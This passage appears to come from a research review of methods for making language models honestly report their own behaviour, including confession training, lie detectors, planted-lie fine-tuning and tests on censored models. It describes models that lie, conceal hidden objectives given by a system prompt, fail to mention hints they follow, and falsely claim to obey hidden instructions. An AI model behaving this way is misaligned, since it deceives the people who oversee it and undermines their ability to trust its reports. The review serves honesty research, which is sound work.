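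Confessions were also often less useful for detecting the influence of hints. In many cases, a monitor that read confessions did worse at this than one that read the chain of thought. A model can follow a hint without breaking any instruction, so a report organised around instructions has no obvious place to mention it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly about what developers ask but not about what they never thought to ask.

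Anthropic tried something similar in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), giving models a special section for honest statements and training that section only on truthful ones. This worked no better than training the model to be more honest in general and then adding the section. Models still lied in the section about the same facts they lied about elsewhere.

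### Learning honesty from planted lies

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) found the widest transfer so far, after fine-tuning models on only 770 examples in which a model admits to factual errors. In unrelated tasks, the models then revealed hidden objectives that a system prompt had given them, and they did so nearly every time when questioned. Transfer from admitting factual errors to revealing hidden objectives is much broader than transfer from one hint to another.

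A serious drawback of the method, however, is that it teaches the model to give false answers as well as to admit them. In each training example, a user asks a factual question, the model gives an answer that is false half the time, and the user asks whether it lied. In Chaurasia, Tan and Li's *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* (2026), GPT-4.1 trained this way gave wrong answers to 48% of held-out questions that it had previously answered correctly. Without this training, the model got 9% of them wrong when asked again, although the summary of the same work gives this figure as essentially zero.

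Chaurasia and colleagues replaced the planted errors with mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes on its own. The error rate was then only 11%, but most of the transfer disappeared. In one test, a prompt told the model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake, and a user then asked whether the answer was true. After training with planted errors, the model admitted to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it called right answers wrong. After training with its own mistakes, the gap was 5 points, the same as without training.

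One explanation is that the model treats its own mistakes as correct, so it has nothing to report. Chaurasia and colleagues compared mistakes that GPT-4.1 made often with ones it made only occasionally, and the training transferred equally poorly to both. But even an occasional mistake is an answer the model sometimes treats as plausible, and it never gave the planted answers. Perhaps admitting an honest mistake and disclosing something hidden are different skills, and only the planted lies train the second. The experiment used one model and mostly one random seed, so it can't settle this.

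According to the review *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic's study of other kinds of dishonesty compared honesty methods across 32 model organisms. Training on self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings that differed from the training data. Three of the five used models trained to lie about particular facts that were absent from the honesty data. The training therefore transferred, but the models were still dishonest in nearly half of the cases.

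Models trained to lie are also doubtful test subjects for honesty methods. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of such models in *Did you lie?* and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. If a model doesn't know the truth, its failure to report it shows little about whether an honesty method works.

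Dishonesty that researchers did not introduce themselves makes a better test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used Chinese models that censor politically sensitive subjects. Fine-tuning these models on general honesty data, which did not target the censorship, made them answer truthfully more often. The strongest methods also worked on larger open models.

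Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned models to detect lies that open models had told. When the lies differed from those in training, the fine-tuned detectors did hardly better than models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat them. To report accurately on its earlier answers, a model needs an ability similar to lie detection, though detecting a lie is different from not telling one.

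### Honesty or a set of learned admissions

A generally honest model would change its reports when its behaviour changed. A model that had only learned certain admissions would keep making them.

Turpin and colleagues' model passed half of this test. As it began to follow new cues, it also began to admit that they influenced its answers, even when reinforcement learning had never rewarded it for following those cues. But late in training, it also reported being influenced by cues that had not changed its answers.

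*Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* studied models trained to obey a hidden instruction in the user's prompt. After self-report training, the models often stopped obeying the instruction but still claimed that they did. A test that only checks whether a model admits to obeying would count these false claims as honest. Anthropic used models of the same kind in its comparison but didn't report how often they still obeyed, so part of the gain it measured may come from false confessions.

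Researchers could test both halves together by training a model to admit the influence of cues, then fine-tuning it on answers alone so that it ignores one cue it used to follow and follows another it used to ignore. Because the second round would contain no explanations, it would not teach the model what to report. An honest model would stop mentioning the first cue as a reason and start mentioning the second.

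Tests of influences that nobody planted would also help. After admission training, Turpin and colleagues' model sometimes wrote that it was "biased toward one of the first options", although its training had never mentioned the order of the options. Turpin and colleagues could not tell whether this was true. Researchers could swap the options and check whether the model's answers changed more often when it made this claim than when it didn't. If so, the model would be reporting an influence that it had not been trained to report.
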